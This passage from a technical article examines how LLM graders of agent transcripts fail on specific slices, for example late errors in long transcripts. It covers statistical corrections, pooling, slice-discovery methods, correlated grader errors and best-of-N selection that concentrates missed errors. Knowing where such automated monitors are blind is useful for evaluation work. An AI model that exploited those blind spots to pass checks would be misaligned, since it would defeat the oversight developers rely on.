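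Holm's method limits such false alarms. For each cell, the team calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the grader were 90% accurate there. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%.

The correction also makes real failures harder to detect. Without it, a cell of 30 transcripts needs 7 mistakes to count as less than 90% accurate, but under the strictest corrected comparison it needs 9. If the grader's true accuracy in a cell is 70%, the chance of detecting the failure falls from 84% to 57%. The late-error cell, with 24 mistakes in 30, exceeds both thresholds. For less obvious cases, the team can label new transcripts from the suspicious cell alone. Those labels are used for only one test, so they need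 no correction for the other 19.

Whether a team needs to correct for testing several cells depends on what it plans to claim. The invented team's plan has nine cells of faulty transcripts. If the grader missed exactly 5% of errors in all nine, there would be a 36% chance that it caught all 59 in at least one of them. A team that wants to publish a list of cells that passed, and be 95% confident that every listed cell has a miss rate below 5%, therefore needs a stricter test. With Holm's method, 102 faulty transcripts per cell are enough if the grader misses none, which raises the total from 531 to 918. A team that makes a claim only if all nine cells pass needs no correction. Its claim would be false only if a cell with a miss rate of 5% or more also passed, and the chance of that is below 5%.

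### Partial pooling

Estimates for small cells can also draw on data from similar cells. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, notes that separate estimates for many small groups can exaggerate the differences between them. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the value predicted from the other groups, and moves it most when the group's own data are weakest.

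Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a version of this called empirical Bayes. For a cell with measured rate $s_c$ and predicted rate $f_c$, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat{s}_c = \frac{A}{A+v_c}\,s_c + \frac{v_c}{A+v_c}\,f_c$$

Here $v_c$ is the sampling variance of the measured rate, which is large in a small cell. $A$ describes how far true rates typically lie from their predictions. The method estimates $A$ from all the cells together by subtracting the average sampling variance from the average squared gap between measured and predicted rates.

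The researchers tried this on four small LLMs and a range of question-answering datasets, each with 40 to more than 200 subgroups. On multiple-choice questions, the squared error was on average 30% lower than with separate estimates, and the confidence intervals were 20% narrower. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a related model that reduces the chance variation of a small task. *Model-based metrics* (2021) also reports narrower and often more accurate intervals for small groups, but warns that pooling makes the estimates for different groups depend on one another.

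These gains are averages over groups, and pooling can hide a real failure. Suppose the predicted sensitivity is 90% for every cell, and all cells but the late-error cell differ from it only by sampling noise. In the late-error cell, the grader caught 6 of 30 errors, or 20%. With 20 cells in total, the formula gives a pooled estimate of 33% for that cell. With 200 cells it gives 68%, because so many ordinary cells make large differences look rare. Pooling pulls the estimate further toward the prediction when the cell is smaller. If the grader had caught 1 of 5 late errors, also 20%, the estimate with 20 cells would be 61%.

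In the health study, pooling is the cautious choice because it keeps a group from qualifying for a policy through a lucky result. But pooling is risky for a grader that does well on average, because it makes the worst cells look better.

Confidence intervals from this method can still be wrong for a failing cell. Fogliato and colleagues warn that their 95% guarantee applies to the average over all groups, not to each one. With 20 cells, the intervals could always contain the true value for 19 and never for the failing one, and average coverage would still be 95%. A team can use pooled estimates to decide which cells to investigate, but it should certify a cell only on that cell's own labels. Including length and error position in the prediction can also reduce the smoothing, because a cell of long transcripts with late errors then borrows information mainly from similar cells.

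### A reporting rule

A simple rule would require developers to publish the overall figure along with the number of labels and a 95% bound for every cell they declared before grading. The bound would be a lower bound on sensitivity for faulty transcripts and an upper bound on the false-positive rate for sound ones. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that a single pair of rates for all the data mixes cases of different difficulty, which is a reason to report both rates separately for each cell.

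The report for the 1,000-transcript example would look like this. The bounds come from the Clopper-Pearson method, of which the zero-miss rule is a special case.

| Cell | Labels | Measure | Result | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | Agreement | 93.7% | At least 92.3% |
| Short, sound | 600 | False-positive rate | 2.0% | At most 3.2% |
| Short, faulty | 300 | Sensitivity | 92.0% | At least 88.9% |
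| Long, sound | 70 | False-positive rate | 4.3% | At most 10.7% |
| Long, late error | 30 | Sensitivity | 20.0% | At least 9.1% |

Anyone can recalculate the bounds from the counts. If the developer had promised a sensitivity of at least 80% in every faulty cell, a reader could see that the grader had failed on late errors. To pass in a cell of 30 transcripts, the grader could have missed at most two. A cell with too few labels to pass stays in the table as "not certified", so a developer can't make the report look better by leaving it out. The confidence level applies to each bound separately, so a claim about which cells passed still needs the correction for multiple comparisons.

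The bounds apply only to transcripts like those the team sampled or constructed. Each cell is also an average, so it can hide failures on a smaller slice that nobody declared, just as the overall figure hid failures on late errors. If the human labels are wrong, adding more of them tightens the bound without making it more accurate.

A bound also applies to only one version of the grader. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* treats any change to the model, prompt format, rubric, output settings, answer parser or serving software as a new grader. In its tests, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 pairs, but made no such mistake on 96 pairs of identical programs graded with a different rubric. For models served over the internet, the researchers could check only the name the service reported, so a provider could have changed the model without their knowledge.

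## How can failing slices be found when nobody has labelled them?

A validation plan covers only the slices that the team has thought of. To find others, people still have to check some of the grader's verdicts, because nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. But the team has no label for the property that the mistakes share. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such properties in X-rays, and all three can be applied to transcripts.

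### Listing, auditing and clustering

Schema completion means listing the important subsets in advance and labelling the test data for each. The invented team's 15 cells are an example. A professional body can agree on such a list, so that all developers report the same subsets. But the list doesn't help with subsets it omits, and nobody can label every conceivable subset. The list can also go out of date, because new treatments change what X-rays look like, and new tools could similarly change transcripts.

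Error auditing means reading the mistakes and looking for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. An auditor also needs to look for the suspected pattern among the cases the grader got right. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, the grader missed the errors in 24 of the 300 faulty short transcripts (8%) and 24 of the 30 faulty long ones (80%). Someone who read only those 48 misses would see an even split and might conclude that length doesn't matter. Auditing takes less labelling than schema completion, but it depends on the auditor recognising the pattern, and a rare slice may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice one.

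Algorithmic measurement uses software to search for subsets. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the test images in each class by the network's internal representation of them, the list of numbers from which it computes its verdict. They used k-means, which divides data into *k* clusters around their averages, and tried two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the pair whose clusters were furthest apart.

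On the pneumothorax images, 84% of the low-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster, so a person looking through the two clusters would probably have noticed the drains. The method failed on MURA, the dataset of bone and joint X-rays. The network was much worse at detecting degenerative joint disease than at its task overall, but the disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference too small to draw attention.

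A team could use an embedding model to turn each transcript into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and then cluster the lists. But with a minimum cluster size of 100, the 30 long transcripts with late errors could not form their own cluster.

### GEORGE and Domino

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, found that k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Their method, GEORGE, tries to find these too:

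1. Train a network on the ordinary labels and take its internal representation of each example.
2. Compress the representations into fewer dimensions.
3. Divide each class into clusters, choosing their number by how well separated they are. Then split them further to find small groups, and discard the splits that look spurious.
4. Compare accuracy across the clusters.
5. Retrain the network to do as well as possible on its worst cluster.

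A developer who only wants to find weak slices can stop after step 4. In one test, a network classified faces as blond or not blond. It was 95.7% accurate overall but only 40.3% accurate on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. Its accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%, so the clusters revealed a serious failure but understated it.

The clusters were also hard to interpret. In every trial, one cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men. But they sometimes made up as little as 14% of that cluster, so someone who opened a few of its images might see mostly blond women. Representations from a separate, general-purpose image model gave a much purer cluster, at least 93% blond men, but did worse than the network's own representations on the other datasets.

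Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, added a description of each slice. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each input into numbers with a model trained on pairs of inputs and texts, so that an image and a phrase with the same meaning get similar numbers.
2. Group examples that have similar numbers, the same true label and the same prediction, so that each group tends to contain one kind of mistake.
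3. Average the numbers in each group, subtract the average for its most common class, and find the phrase that comes closest to the result.

The researchers also built a large test for such methods, with 1,235 cases that use photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. Each case has a dataset and a classifier known to be weak on at least one slice. Domino found the weak slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. When a spurious cue had caused the weakness, sorting photographs by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's grouping.

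Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices the researchers knew were there, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a classifier has no failing slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security, and advise developers to keep testing on representative, accurately labelled data.

### CAPRA starts from named properties

CAPRA, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Metadata*, is for medical images that lack records of properties such as the patient's age or the quality of the image. It predicts them instead:

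1. For each property on a list, a model predicts the value from the image.
2. A small set of images with known values serves to correct the predicted probabilities.
3. The method compares the classifier's error rates across the predicted groups. It gives most weight to properties that it can predict reliably and that make a large difference to the error rate.

The researchers compared CAPRA's groups with those from two other methods. One clusters image features, and the other, ExMap, clusters maps of the image regions that influenced the classifier. The table shows how often each grouping agreed with the true value of the property most closely tied to failure.

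| Grouping | Retina photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | 37.6% | 29.1% | 72.2% |
| ExMap | 37.4% | 27.8% | 84.2% |
| CAPRA | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% |

CAPRA had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from labels for these properties and the other two had not. ExMap still did better on the chest X-rays. CAPRA needs only a small number of these labels. On the retina photographs, most of the improvement came as the share of images with labelled properties rose from 2% to 5%.

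People could label a few hundred transcripts for a property such as "the agent repaired an earlier mistake", and an LLM could predict it for the rest. Schema completion would then need much less human labelling, but it still couldn't find a slice defined by a property that nobody had named. The most important property also differed between datasets. It was age for the retina photographs and the lesion's location on the body for the skin images, so a list of properties that works for a coding agent may not suit a customer-service agent.

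### Features may leave out the cause of the failure

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) raises a more basic objection to clustering a network's internal representations. Training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as differences between X-ray machines. If this variation causes mistakes, the representations may no longer contain it, and then no clustering method could recover it.

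They therefore clustered images by their frequency spectrum, a measure of how much coarse and fine detail an image contains. For one condition in one dataset, the classifier's AUC was 0.835 overall and ranged from 0.824 to 0.863 across groups split by age, sex or camera view. In the worst frequency cluster, it was only 0.645.

That figure matches the result for a group the researchers formed by merging all clusters of fewer than ten images. These images may have nothing in common except being unusual, and the researchers could not readily explain the changes in performance by demographics or by anything visible in the images. A developer would learn that the classifier is unreliable on unusual images, but not which images to collect to improve it.

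Sohoni and colleagues partly answer the objection. A network computes its verdict from its final representation, so if its accuracy differs between two subsets with the same label, their representations must differ too. But the difference may not reveal the cause. When a grader misses a late error, it may represent the transcript much as it would a sound one. The grader would then represent missed errors differently from caught ones, but without any sign that the missed errors were late.

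The argument also applies only to a network's own representations, which developers usually can't see when they use a grader over the internet. A separate embedding model offers no such guarantee, because it may mostly capture a transcript's topic, which one wrong value at step 140 would hardly change. Simple statistics, such as the number of tokens, the number of tool calls and the share of calls that failed, would be the nearest equivalent of a frequency spectrum, and they don't depend on what any model has learned to discard.

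### Tests on graders

A limited search found no test of automatic slice discovery on graders of agent transcripts. The closest work on graders is *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), which searches for altered versions of single answers that a reward model scores wrongly.

Other studies look for patterns in the mistakes of models that answer questions or classify text. *ProbeLLM* (2026) clusters wrong answers, each paired with a description of what went wrong, and then has an LLM summarise each cluster. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests whether prompting or clustering can recover failure patterns the researchers already know. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), software chooses which mistakes a person should check to see whether they belong to a suspected slice. On several slices of toxic comments,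 this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available slice labels.

The other two methods, schema completion and error auditing, have been used on transcripts for longer. Benchmarks that report accuracy by length or error position, such as *AgentProcessBench* and *LongRCA Bench*, use a form of schema completion. Error auditing only requires people to read transcripts, including those the grader passed.

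### Flagged transcripts can't reveal missed errors

Reviewing the transcripts a grader flags, as many teams would naturally do, does not reveal the errors it misses. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, the grader flags 297, of which 282 are faulty. A team that reads all 297 will find that 95% of the flags are correct, but it will not find any of the 48 missed errors, which are all among the 703 transcripts that the grader passed.

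*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows how much a team can overlook this way. The study tested a food and drink ordering agent in simulated conversations with customers of a Singapore coffee brand. An LLM grader scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate check, the gate, decided whether the conversation passed. People also read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred.

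In one batch, the automated system captured two of the nine patterns that people confirmed (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects but the gate flagged no conversations, so a team that reviewed only flagged conversations would have found none of the defects.

However, the zero does not reflect the problems the grader recorded, because the gate ignored the grader's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent gave no response, crashed or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote bug notes on 125, but none of these notes led the gate to fail a conversation. Of the notes, 114 described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming an order. The rubric had no category for such problems, and the grader scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

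Even the two captured patterns probably came from a log of the grader's low scores. The study attributes them to the gate, but according to the study's own numbering, the conversations with these patterns were among the 100 in which the gate flagged nothing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the grader often detected the defects but the software discarded its notes. This may overrate the grader, because they sorted the notes by keyword and didn't check each one against a human verdict. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. The grader had written notes on 57% of conversations, so many of them could have been false alarms.

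According to the study, the grader did better on problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than on problems where the evidence was spread over several turns. In one conversation, a customer asks for the price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine and then tells the agent to confirm the order. To judge the agent's response, the grader has to connect "the order" with a proposal three turns earlier. The conversations had only five to nine customer turns, so a grader can have this difficulty even in short transcripts.

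Human reviewers missed defects too. The two annotators agreed on only eight defective conversations, and seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them overlooked. A single analyst reviewed the batch with 23 known defects, so the true number may be higher.

### A cheap search plan

A team can start by reviewing a random sample of passed transcripts. In the 1,000-transcript example, a sample of 100 would contain about seven missed errors, three or four of them in long transcripts. The logs already record length, so the team can also sample more of the long transcripts, with no added work except reading them. Of the 91 long transcripts that the grader passed, 24 contain an error (26%), compared with 24 of the 612 short ones (4%). Reading 30 of those 91 would turn up about eight missed errors.

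It can then run a second grader, preferably from a different provider, and oversample the transcripts on which the two disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) did something similar for exams held as chats with an LLM. The original grader gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, and a grader from another model family gave it to only 2. The two authors then regraded ten attempts themselves. One was more lenient than both automated regrades. The other was stricter than the first, and their grades overlapped with the automated ones. The disagreement exposed an unclear standard as much as a faulty grader. The graders also read the chats differently, one turn by turn and the other all at once. A disagreement is therefore a reason to read a transcript, but it doesn't show which grader is right.

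Once people have labelled these transcripts, the team can fit a small decision tree, which splits data by a series of yes-or-no questions. At each split, the software picks the question about length, task type or error position that best separates the grader's mistakes from its correct verdicts. Sound transcripts have no error position, so the team needs one tree for missed errors and another for false alarms. The tree for missed errors also needs examples of errors the grader caught, so the team should review some flagged transcripts. It should weight each transcript by its chance of selection, as before.

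In the example, a tree would find the slice immediately by splitting on transcript length. The split wouldn't show whether length or lateness was responsible, because every error in the long transcripts is late. The team would have to add long transcripts with early errors to find out.

Two or three questions are enough, since each split leaves fewer transcripts in a group. The team should check the worst group on newly labelled transcripts, as with any cell that looks bad.

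### Errors that both graders share

Comparing two graders can't reveal an error that both miss, and such errors are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM graders with Jev, a model that only assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. The graders judged essays, dialogues and written answers against rubrics. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, another model of the same kind, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

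If a second grader also missed half of the 24 late errors that the first grader missed in long transcripts, disagreements between the two would expose the other 12. If it missed 96% of them, disagreements would expose only one. The real overlap between graders' mistakes on agent transcripts is unknown, and Rao and Callison-Burch's figures cover only the most confident errors on much shorter texts.

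Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, they provide about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine graders were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where a search for disagreements would probably find nothing. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which made them worth about 3.5. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models they tested, even when these came from different providers.

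Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared mistakes. For transcripts, that set must include some that every grader passed. The random sample in the search plan provides them, but it will often miss a rare slice. If a failing slice makes up 0.3% of passed transcripts, a random sample of 100 has a 26% chance of including at least one transcript from it.

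## What happens to failure rates and model comparisons when the grader fails on one slice?

Teams use graders to estimate how often an agent fails, to compare agents, to choose the best of several attempts and to train new models. A grader that fails on one slice can mislead them in all of these uses.

### A reversed ranking

Suppose the grader from the 1,000-transcript example evaluates two agents. Agent A writes only short transcripts and fails 30% of the time. Agent B writes only long ones and fails 40% of the time, and every failure involves a late error.

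On short transcripts, the grader flags 92% of the faulty ones and 2% of the sound ones, so its reported failure rate for A is 0.30 × 0.92 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 29%. On long transcripts, it flags 20% of the faulty ones and 4.3% of the sound ones, so its reported rate for B is 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.043 = 10.6%. B seems to fail about a third as often as A, although its true failure rate is 40% and A's is 30%. Even if B failed every time, the grader would flag only 20% of its transcripts, and B would still look better than A.

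### Correcting the reported rate

If a grader has sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, and the true failure rate is $\theta$, the reported rate is $r = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM graders. The result depends on which error rates the team uses. Over all 1,000 transcripts, the grader's sensitivity is 85.5% and its false-positive rate is 2.2%.

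| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 30% | 40% |
| Reported by the grader | 29.0% | 10.6% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 32.2% | 10.0% |
| Corrected with rates for the agent's own transcript length | 30% | 40% |

The pooled correction makes the comparison worse. A's apparent disadvantage grows from 18 points to 22, when A is actually 10 points better.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction remains unbiased when the new transcripts differ from the labelled ones, but only if the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. Both rates could plausibly stay the same if only the share of faulty transcripts changes. Here, sensitivity differs between the two agents because it depends on transcript length, and their transcripts differ in length.

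### Why the correction can be unstable

The corrected rate for B is right only because the example uses the grader's exact error rates. A team would have to estimate those rates from the validation set, which contains only 30 long transcripts with late errors. The grader caught 6 of them. If it had caught 7, the corrected rate would be 33%. With 5 it would be 51%, and with 3 it would be 110%, which is impossible.

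The cause is the denominator, $s - f$, which statisticians call Youden's J. If a grader flagged faulty and sound transcripts equally often, J would be zero. The reported rate would then be the same whatever the true failure rate, so no formula could recover the true one. When J is small, a large change in the true rate barely moves the reported one, and the correction has to magnify that small movement along with any error in it. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

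$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

$n$ is the number of transcripts the grader has scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of transcripts that humans labelled sound and faulty. With the labels in the example and unlimited graded transcripts, the 95% margin on A's corrected rate is ±1.3 points for short transcripts, where J is 0.90. The margin on B's corrected rate is ±41 points for long transcripts, where J is 0.157. The correction removes the bias, but the margin on B's rate is too wide to tell which agent is better.

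Labelling B's transcripts by hand and ignoring the grader would be more efficient. If people labelled 100 of them at random, the estimated failure rate would have a margin of error of about ±10 points, compared with about ±37 points if the team used the same labels only to correct the grader's reported rate.

Small labelled sets can also leave the corrected estimate biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* considers a grader that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, with equal numbers of each labelled. The corrected estimate needs roughly 3 labels to be reliably less biased than the raw one if the grader is 90% accurate, 110 if it is 55% accurate and 2,550 if it is 51% accurate.

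### When grader error differs between the things compared

The error in a comparison depends on how differently the grader treats the two sides. For each side, the reported rate minus the true rate is

$$b = f(1-\theta) - (1-s)\theta$$

False alarms raise $b$ and missed errors lower it. When two models are compared, the error in the difference between their reported failure rates is the difference between their values of $b$. In the example, $b$ is −1.0 points for A and −29.4 for B, so B's reported failure rate is 18.4 points below A's even though its true rate is 10 points above.

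In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) measured this effect in a study of how prompts influence false claims. Six LLMs answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists under several prompts, some neutral and some pressing the model to answer. A rule-based grader, with an LLM for ambiguous cases, marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. The reference labels came from another LLM, Mistral Large 3.

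In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the automatic labels matched the reference 92.4% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.916. But the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. These counts are small, and a test across all six prompts did not establish that the rates differ.

The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under each of four prompts. With the automatic labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. With the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, and the interval included zero. The automatic labels overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed.

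Crayton also applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to one comparison that had kept its direction, using separate error rates for each prompt. The correction reduced an apparent 11.3-point increase to 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 because each prompt had only 48 labelled responses. The paper recommends labelling the same cases on both sides of a comparison instead. Its main weakness is its lack of human labels. A second LLM disagreed with the reference on only 4.75% of the matched responses, but the second LLM and the reference could share mistakes.

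### Reused calibration

Human labels are expensive, so a team may measure a grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two graders read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and judged whether it led to the correct option. The study took the true labels from the answer key and used a third of the questions to measure the graders' error rates.

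Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on biology. The table gives the estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
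| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts already gave the difference between the models the wrong sign, and reusing Qwen's error rates for Gemma made the estimated difference about two to three times as large. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, so using Qwen's rates counts most of those rejections as real mistakes by Gemma. The formula then divides by Qwen's J of 0.38, which magnifies the error by a factor of 2.6.

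Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals too wide to use, because J for Gemma was only 0.09 with Mistral Large. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, was the only method whose estimate had the right sign. It starts from each model's accuracy on the human-labelled answers and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's verdicts on labelled and unlabelled answers, giving the adjustment little weight when the grader is poor. It still overestimated Gemma's lead, at about three times the true value.

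Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether it differs, but this check doesn't always reveal the problem. On mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically significant for either grader. Yet reusing error rates produced confident deficits of 8.9 and 5.7 points for Gemma, which was actually ahead by 0.3 points.

The result covers only two models and a few subjects. The graders also judged reasoning, while the answer key checked only the final option, so some apparent grader errors may be fair objections to poor reasoning that reached the right answer.

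### Do equal mixes of transcripts solve the problem?

One reply is that a failing slice does no harm to a comparison if all the systems have the same mix of transcripts, because the grader's mistakes then affect them equally. There is some truth in this. If two agents have the same mix, and the grader's error rates on each slice are the same for both, the reported difference between them is

$$r_B - r_A = \sum_i w_i\,(s_i - f_i)(\theta_{B,i} - \theta_{A,i})$$

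where $w_i$ is the share of transcripts in slice $i$. As long as sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate everywhere, an agent that is better on every slice also gets the better score. The difference is too small, but the ranking is right.

The ranking can still reverse when each agent is better on a different slice. Suppose agents C and D each produce equal numbers of short and long transcripts, and all errors in the long ones occur late.

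| | Fails on short | Fails on long | True overall rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 20% | 40% | 30% | 15.3% |
| Agent D | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17.4% |

D is much more reliable than C, but the grader registers only 16% of any difference on long transcripts, where D is better, and 90% on short ones, where C is better.

Equal mixes are also hard to arrange. Two agents given the same tasks can still produce different mixes, because each agent determines the length of its own transcripts and the position of its errors. For example, an agent that learns to avoid early mistakes may have mostly late ones left. In Fiedler's experiment, both models answered the same questions, but the grader's error rates differed so much between them that the ranking reversed. Different error rates can also distort results when the grader isn't an LLM. Lù and colleagues found that rule-based checks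 rejected many valid runs by web agents, so certain agents' reported success rates were lower than experts would have given them.

A grader's mistakes sometimes cancel when two models are compared. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated the accuracy of both models by 39 points, but its estimate of the difference between them was almost exactly right (2.5 points, against a true 2.6). Fiedler describes this as luck, because the same cancellation did not occur with the other grader. A team deciding whether an agent is safe to deploy also needs the actual failure rate, which an accurate estimate of the difference between agents does not provide.

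A team that relies on this reply should therefore use its logs to compare transcript length and task type across the agents. It also needs some human labels for each agent's transcripts to check that the grader's error rates are similar across agents within each slice.

### Estimating each slice separately

If the grader's error rates differ only between slices, the team can correct each slice with its own error rates and then combine the results. For agent C, correcting with pooled error rates changes the reported failure rate from 15.3% to 15.7%, while correcting each slice separately gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%. But the estimate for the long transcripts is as unstable as B's was.

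Shen and colleagues developed a method, stratified constrained maximum likelihood, that reduces this instability. It combines a small set of outputs that have both human and grader labels with a much larger set that has only grader labels:

1. Divide the outputs into groups, or strata.
2. Within each stratum, use the human labels to calculate a plausible range for the grader's sensitivity and another for its false-positive rate. By default, these are 75% credible intervals.
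3. Find the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make all the observed labels most probable, while keeping the two error rates inside their ranges.
4. Average the strata's failure rates, weighted by their size.

The ranges prevent a few unlucky labels from producing implausible error rates. The researchers tested the method on a toxic comment classifier and on the safety of LLM responses. Without strata, the method lowered mean squared error by up to about 9%. With strata, its error was up to 23% lower than that of competing methods on toxic comments and more than 30% lower on safety when human labels were scarce.

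These gains depend on the ranges containing the true error rates. Otherwise, some bias can remain however much data the team collects. The theoretical analysis, which uses fixed values for the error rates instead of ranges, shows that a mistaken false-positive rate matters most when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 5%, a small mistake in the false-positive rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in sensitivity.

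The strata in these experiments were also based on the grader's confidence, not on length. If a grader confidently passes a long transcript with a late error, that transcript goes into the same stratum as easy short ones. A team could stratify by length and task type, although the published gains don't show how well that would work. Error position can't define a stratum because it isn't known for unlabelled transcripts, so a correction for long transcripts still assumes that the labelled and unlabelled ones have a similar mix of early and late errors.

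### When the grader chooses between attempts

Developers often let an agent attempt a task many times and submit an attempt that the grader passes. This removes the failures the grader detects, so the failures that remain are the ones it misses. Suppose half of an agent's transcripts are short and fail at A's rate, and the other half are long and fail at B's rate. Late errors in long transcripts account for 57% of the agent's failures before grading, but 93% of the failures that the grader passes.

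Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer. Suppose the team picks at random from the attempts that pass, and submits nothing if none do. For independent attempts at a task, the chance of success after $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{(1-f)(1-\theta)}{(1-f)(1-\theta) + (1-s)\theta}\,\left(1 - r^N\right)$$

Selecting an attempt that passes the grader cannot raise the chance of a correct result above the share of passing attempts that are correct, no matter how many attempts the agent makes. If every task is equally hard for the agent, selection raises A's success rate from 70% to almost 97%, but it can raise B's only from 60% to 64%.

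Picking the highest-scoring attempt can be worse. If 2% of an agent's attempts contain an error the grader misses and end with a summary so confident that they get the top score, overall accuracy barely changes. But a set of 50 attempts has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and one will then be selected. In Iyengar's tests on mathematics, picking the answer with the highest combined score from several graders was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by LLM verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than selection with a single LLM verdict.

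Errors in even a fairly accurate check can remove much of the benefit of extra attempts. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model solved 20.9% of school mathematics problems in one attempt. Selecting from 32 attempts raised this to 77.2% with a perfect check, but to only 53.1% when the researchers flipped 10% of the verdicts and 28.7% when they flipped 30%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the best number of attempts is finite and low when checks are imperfect.

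*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that missed errors accumulate on hard problems. The study grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model made before an automatic check passed one. Human experts reviewed a sample of the answers that had passed and judged 28% wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. For the five-to-eight group, two LLM graders judged only 24% and 13% wrong.

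This can happen even if the check has the same error rates on hard and easy problems. Suppose it passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. About 9% of passing answers are wrong when the model solves a problem half the time, but 66% are wrong when it solves the problem 5% of the time.

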